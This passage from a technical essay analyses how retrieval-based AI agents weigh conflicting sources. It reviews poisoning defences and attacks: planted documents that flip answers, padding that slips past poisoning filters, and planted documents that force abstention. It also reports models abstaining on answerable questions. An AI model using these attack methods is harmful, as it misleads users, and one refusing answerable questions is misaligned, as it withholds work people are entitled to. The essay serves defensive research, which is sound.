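Provenance partly solves this problem, because an agent can use a new source without trusting it if the source points to something the agent can check. Suppose Carey's new homepage gives his employer as UCI and links to the university's staff list. The agent can read the list and, if it confirms the claim, trust the claim as much as it trusts the list, regardless of how much it trusts the homepage. An adversary's page can link to the same list, but the list won't support the claim that Carey works for BEA unless the adversary also manages to change it.

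This doesn't help someone whose own observation is the original evidence. A resident who reports a chemical spill from a new account has no earlier document to link to, and until someone else checks the site, the report is hard to distinguish from an invented one.

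## When an agent should answer, check further or abstain

When an agent's only evidence of a chemical spill is one resident's report, it can repeat the report, look for other evidence or decline to answer. The choice depends on three things the agent can work out separately: the most probable answer, its confidence in that answer, and the number of planted or altered sources it would take to change the answer. Truth-discovery methods produce the first two, and the certificates described earlier provide the third for simple votes.

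### Why a high probability is not enough

ACCU's probabilities assume that sources make errors independently. Suppose an agent finds several pages that all give the same value, each with a reliability of .8, and there are five possible false values. Suppose also that the prior probability that one person controlled all the pages and made them agree on a falsehood was 10%.

| Pages that agree | ACCU's probability | Chance that honest pages would all agree | Probability allowing for the adversary |
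|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .80 | 100% | .72 |
| 3 | .9994 | 51% | .82 |
| 5 | above .9999 | 33% | .75 |
| 10 | above .9999 | 11% | .49 |

Ten unpoisoned pages of this quality would rarely all agree, while an adversary's pages always do. If all ten agree, the chance of an adversary therefore rises from 10% to 51%, and the value is slightly more likely to be false than true.

The 10% chance of an attack is a guess, and an agent has no good way to improve on it because adversaries choose which questions to attack. That is the main reason to report separately the third quantity, the number of planted pages it would take to change the answer, which doesn't depend on that guess.

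Training a model to state its confidence accurately doesn't remove the problem. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports a training method that cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from .357 to .036 on ordinary questions. That average doesn't measure how reliable the model's confidence is on the single question an attacker targets.

Filters that score documents for signs of poisoning can fail in a similar way. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) tested their own filter, which caught every planted document in a medical collection at its chosen threshold. When they padded those documents to a normal length with shuffled words, 98.6% scored below the threshold and got through, although the filter still ranked a planted document as more suspicious than a genuine one about 95% of the time. A new threshold that allowed 5% false alarms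 reduced the misses to 32.1%, but an operator would first have to notice that the attack had changed.

### The Carey row as a decision

Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, abstaining costs 1 and a wrong answer costs 20. If the agent's answer has a probability p of being right, answering costs 20 × (1 − p) on average. The agent should answer only if

20 × (1 − p) < 1, which means p > .95

If a wrong answer is c times as bad as abstaining, the agent should answer only when the probability that it is correct is above 1 − 1/c. Using sources S1, S2 and S3, ACCU gave UCI a probability of .92. With c = 20, answering has an expected loss of 1.6, compared with 1 for abstaining, so the agent should not answer yet.

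Kumar and Sahaym use a similar rule for blocking documents. If admitting a planted document does ρ times as much harm as blocking an honest one, the filter should block any document whose probability of being planted exceeds 1/(1 + ρ). When ρ is 20, the threshold is 4.8%. The rule is sound, but it made no difference in 12 of the 26 settings they examined. When a filter's scores are all close to 0 or 1, almost any threshold blocks the same documents.

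The next step is to calculate how many planted votes would overturn UCI. S3 already gives BEA one vote with a ratio of 3.3, and each further vote with a reliability of .4 multiplies BEA's ratio by another 3.3.

| Further votes for BEA | BEA's ratio | Probability of UCI | Probability of BEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | .92 | .02 |
| 1 | 11 | .88 | .06 |
| 2 | 37 | .77 | .18 |
| 3 | 123 | .55 | .42 |
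| 4 | 412 | .28 | .71 |

It takes four more votes to overturn the answer, or three if the agent re-estimates reliabilities. An adversary who can edit S1 needs no extra pages, because S1 is the only source supporting UCI.

Whether it is enough for an answer to withstand three malicious votes depends on how hard it is for an attacker to control a vote. Four registered contributors to a company database may be hard to corrupt, while four websites are easy to set up. An answer can also pass the probability test and still be easy to overturn. The answer supported by the three agreeing pages in the first table easily clears .95, but three planted pages that seem equally reliable and support another answer would produce a tie.

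### A procedure

These calculations suggest the following steps for an agent with conflicting sources:

1. **Group the claims by item and meaning.** Otherwise two honest sources that write an employer's name differently compete with each other, and last year's employer competes with this year's.
2. **Count claims with a common evidence root once.** This stops repetition from adding weight. In the full table of five sources, S3, S4 and S5 become one vote for BEA.
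3. **Weigh the remaining claims by reliability.** Measurements on questions with known answers are the best basis, because estimates from agreement reward sources that share errors. For Carey, this step gives UCI its .92.
4. **Calculate the attack that the answer would survive.** The probability doesn't show this. Here, four planted votes or one altered source would change the answer.
5. **If the result is too weak, look for evidence of a different kind.** Repeating the search may only find more pages by the same adversary. A university's staff list has a different origin, and an adversary would have to corrupt it in a different way.
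6. **Answer, present the disagreement or abstain.** The agent answers if the value passes both tests. If strong evidence remains on two sides, it gives both values and their sources. Otherwise it abstains and explains why.

Suppose the agent finds UCI's staff list, which has a reliability of .9 and therefore a ratio of 45. If the list includes Carey, the probability of UCI rises to .998, and an adversary would need seven more votes to overturn that answer instead of four. If the list shows that Carey has left for BEA, the probabilities become about .50 for UCI and .47 for BEA, and the agent should present both. If Carey isn't on the list at all, that counts somewhat against UCI, and the agent should abstain.

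Researchers have tested several of these steps separately. RA-RAG grouped equivalent answers, and Li, Dong and colleagues showed that using measured reliabilities improved every method they tried. Bara's experiments support the second step when the agent already knows the roots, but finding them against an adversary remains untested. Certificates for the fourth step cover simple votes, and Shen and colleagues tested a defence that combines contradictions between documents with their search rank. Using the size of the largest attack an answer can survive to decide when to keep searching is a proposal, as is the full sequence.

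### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

Telling a model to abstain when the evidence is poor only partly protects it from a misleading passage. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested also rarely declined to choose between two equally plausible claims.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) on questions that each came with five passages. Even without an instruction to abstain, the models usually did so when no passage contained an answer, but they answered 58.2% of the questions when one passage stated a false answer and the other four contained none. When told to abstain if the passages were insufficient, they answered at most 1% without the false passage and still 41.6% with it. Asking them to reason step by step as well lowered the 41.6% only to 37.8%. Under this instruction, abstention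 depends on whether there is enough information, and a fluent false passage appears to provide it.

Setiawan then had each model answer again from memory and abstain if a confident memory conflicted with the passages. The models now answered only 13.3% of the questions with a false passage, but they also answered only 33.4% of the questions with good evidence, down from 79.3%. Memory was a poor check here because the models' memories were right on just 12% of the questions used to test false passages, so a conflict was weak evidence that a passage was false. Larger models know more and may do better, but these results are a warning against using memory to decide which passages to trust.

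Models are also often too cautious when there is no attack. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that models sometimes abstained when they had enough information to answer. *MARO* (2026) cites evidence that models answering from documents are often overconfident or overcautious.

### MIRAGE

Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, describe a system that decides whether to use the retrieved evidence at all. It treats each sentence in 20 retrieved passages as a claim. A small language model checks pairs of similar sentences from different passages for support or contradiction. The system also searches for evidence against eight leading claims. It then gives each claim a score:

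score = log(1 + number of supporting claims) + 0.5 × trust in the domain + 0.3 × relevance

The method removes claims one at a time when doing so improves the total score and consistency of the rest. The remaining claims must come from at least two domains, and contradictions may make up no more than 98% of the links between them. If the claims meet both conditions, the model answers from them alone; otherwise, it answers from memory.

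The table gives average factuality scores out of 100 for GPT-4o-mini on four sets of questions that call for long answers. Without retrieval, the model scored 75.9.

| Retrieved passages | Questions on which the system used them | Ordinary RAG | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All genuine | 87.2% | 85.3 | 87.6 |
| Half false | 48.6% | 53.9 | 83.4 |
| All false | 0% | 39.9 | 78.0 |

The middle row is the most impressive because the system recovered most of the lost accuracy when half of the passages were false. Searching for opposing evidence helped, as the score fell to 71.0 without it. This partly supports step 5 of the procedure, although the search drew on the same collection of documents.

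The 0% in the last row deserves more caution. A limit of 98% contradictions excludes almost nothing, so the result probably comes mostly from the requirement for two domains. Removing that requirement lowered the score on false passages from 78.0 to 57.3, while removing the contradiction limit lowered it only to 74.2. The researchers had a model rewrite genuine passages into false ones and told it to include no web addresses. MIRAGE takes a passage's domain from its address and labels any passage without one "unknown". If the rewritten passages lost their addresses, they would all have counted as one domain and failed automatically. It is unclear from the paper whether this happened.

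The rewriting also introduced errors into each passage separately, so the false claims were unlikely to agree with one another. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated misinformation could look trustworthy. An adversary who published a consistent false story on two domains could pass both tests.

### ERA

*ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) sorts training questions by whether the model can answer them without retrieval and whether the retrieved passages contain the answer. It trains the model to answer if either condition holds and to abstain otherwise.

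During training, one added component judges from the question alone whether the evidence supports an answer, and another judges from the question and passages together. Each divides a total of 1 between "supported", "unsupported" and "uncertain". The conflict between them is

conflict = s₁ × u₂ + u₁ × s₂

where s and u are the shares for "supported" and "unsupported". If the first component gives .7 to "supported" and .1 to "unsupported", and the second gives the reverse, the conflict is .50. If the second is mostly uncertain and gives .1 to each, the conflict is only .08. Training puts extra weight on examples with high conflict and a confident judgement of the passages.

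The main score combines the quality of the answers and the abstentions. ERA scored .545 with Qwen3-8B and .604 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with .465 and .524 for the best alternatives. The Llama model abstained on 76% of the questions it had no basis for answering, but 49% of its abstentions were on questions that its memory or the passages could have answered.

Shin and colleagues included altered passages about news events in one test of ERA, but they didn't test it against an adversary who knew the method. The training labels depend on whether passages contain the correct answer, which the researchers knew. A planted passage can state a false answer as clearly as a reliable passage states the correct one, and the training gives the model no way to check who wrote it. ERA is a good approach to missing or irrelevant evidence, but its value against poisoning is still unknown.

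### Cordon-MAS

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, limit what unverified text can influence. Their system divides the work among four components, each run by a language model or a fixed rule:

- The extractor reads the documents and reduces them to short structured claims, each with its source.
- The auditor compares the claims and rejects risky ones.
- The gate decides whether the remaining claims are sufficient, insufficient or conflicting.
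- The synthesizer writes the answer from the approved claims and never receives the original documents.

This separation protects the final answer from persuasive wording and makes hidden instructions harder to pass on. A false claim can still get through in structured form, so the auditor matters most. It calculates

risk = influence on the answer × (1 − support from other documents)

and rejects any claim with a risk above .65. Support is the share of related claims from other documents that agree.

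Across five question sets, attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time, compared with 27.5% without a defence and 14.3% with RobustRAG. Telling the model to look for contradictions worked much less well. On two of the sets, it reduced attack success only from 34% to 24%, and the model sometimes noted a contradiction while reasoning but still endorsed the false claim.

When there was no attack, Cordon-MAS answered about 49% of the questions correctly and 11% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 40%. Ordinary RAG got about 53% right and 47% wrong. Under the decision rule, Cordon-MAS is better than ordinary RAG if a wrong answer is more than about 1.1 times as bad as abstaining. Above about 5.5 times, refusing every question would be better still. In the Carey example, where the ratio is 20, Cordon-MAS would need to be right far more often when it answers to do better than refusing every question.

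The auditor also has trouble with the Carey row itself. In the full table, two of the four other claims agree with S3 on BEA, so its support is .5, its risk can't exceed .5, and the auditor would always accept it. No other claim agrees with S1 on UCI, so its risk equals its influence, and the auditor would reject it if that influence exceeded .65.

Yu and colleagues tested this weakness by planting several documents that supported one another. The planted claims got through the whole system 63.3% of the time. In another test, five planted documents presented a falsehood as a correction of earlier research, and the attack succeeded on 26% of scientific claims even after the researchers added a check against the model's memory. They conclude that the auditor needs evidence from outside the retrieved documents, such as provenance. Steps 2 and 5 of the procedure are meant to supply that evidence.

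### Forcing an agent to abstain

An adversary can exploit an agent's caution. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that one planted document could make a system decline a question that the other retrieved documents answered, and that models with higher scores on safety tests were more vulnerable. A business could use this attack to keep bad reviews out of AI summaries. Unlike a wrong answer, a refusal gives readers no claim to check against other sources.

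Newer models resist the original method better. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the original method blocked 21.5% of GPT-5.2's answers on Natural Questions, and 5.0% after filtering for hidden instructions. PoisonedRAG blocked more, at 42.8% before filtering and 28.7% after. They also developed a method that makes harmless questions appear risky and contains no instruction for a filter to find. After filtering, it blocked more answers than earlier methods.

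An adversary can also force abstention under truth discovery, because disagreement lowers confidence. Suppose a second source as reliable as S1 confirms that Carey works at UCI, which raises the probability to .9995. An adversary would then need eight more votes of reliability .4 to make BEA win, but only five to push UCI just below .95. If the operator also requires the answer to survive five planted votes, three are enough to make the agent abstain, so a stricter rule against false answers makes abstention easier to force.

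Counting sources that share an origin as one would help against crude attempts to create disagreement. The agent can also respond to a conflict by naming the values and their sources instead of refusing. A user learns more from reading that two reliable sources give UCI and five unknown pages give BEA than from getting no answer. However, this also repeats the false claim to users, as some chatbots did with the Pravda network's claims, so the agent should state how strong the evidence is for each value.

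### Old knowledge and the price of checking

An agent can avoid refusing by answering from the model's memory, but this works best for subjects that have changed little since training. MIRAGE's test questions covered many well-known people and institutions, which helps explain why the model scored 75.9 without retrieval. Its memory would be much less useful for recent facts such as Carey's current job or last week's spill. A safer design would treat memory as another source, with a date and a measured reliability, and let the agent abstain if that source is too weak.

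Further checks also take time and money. Cordon-MAS takes 2.2 times as long as ordinary RAG and costs 2.8 times as much. MIRAGE adds little expense because it makes only one call to the main language model and uses a small local model for its roughly 55 to 130 comparisons between claims.

The agent can use the decision rule to decide whether to check further. Before it consults the staff list, its best option is to abstain, which has a loss of 1. Under ACCU's assumptions, there is an 83% chance that the list will confirm UCI, and answering would then have an expected loss of only about .04. If the agent abstains in all other cases, its overall expected loss is about .20. Consulting the list is therefore worthwhile if the check itself adds a loss of less than about .80.

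The threshold is lower when abstaining does more harm. If a wrong answer is only twice as bad as abstaining, the threshold falls to .5, and the agent could answer UCI without consulting the list. For the resident's report of a chemical spill, abstaining could be worse than a false alarm, so the agent should pass the report on at once, labelled as unconfirmed, and check with the emergency services afterwards.
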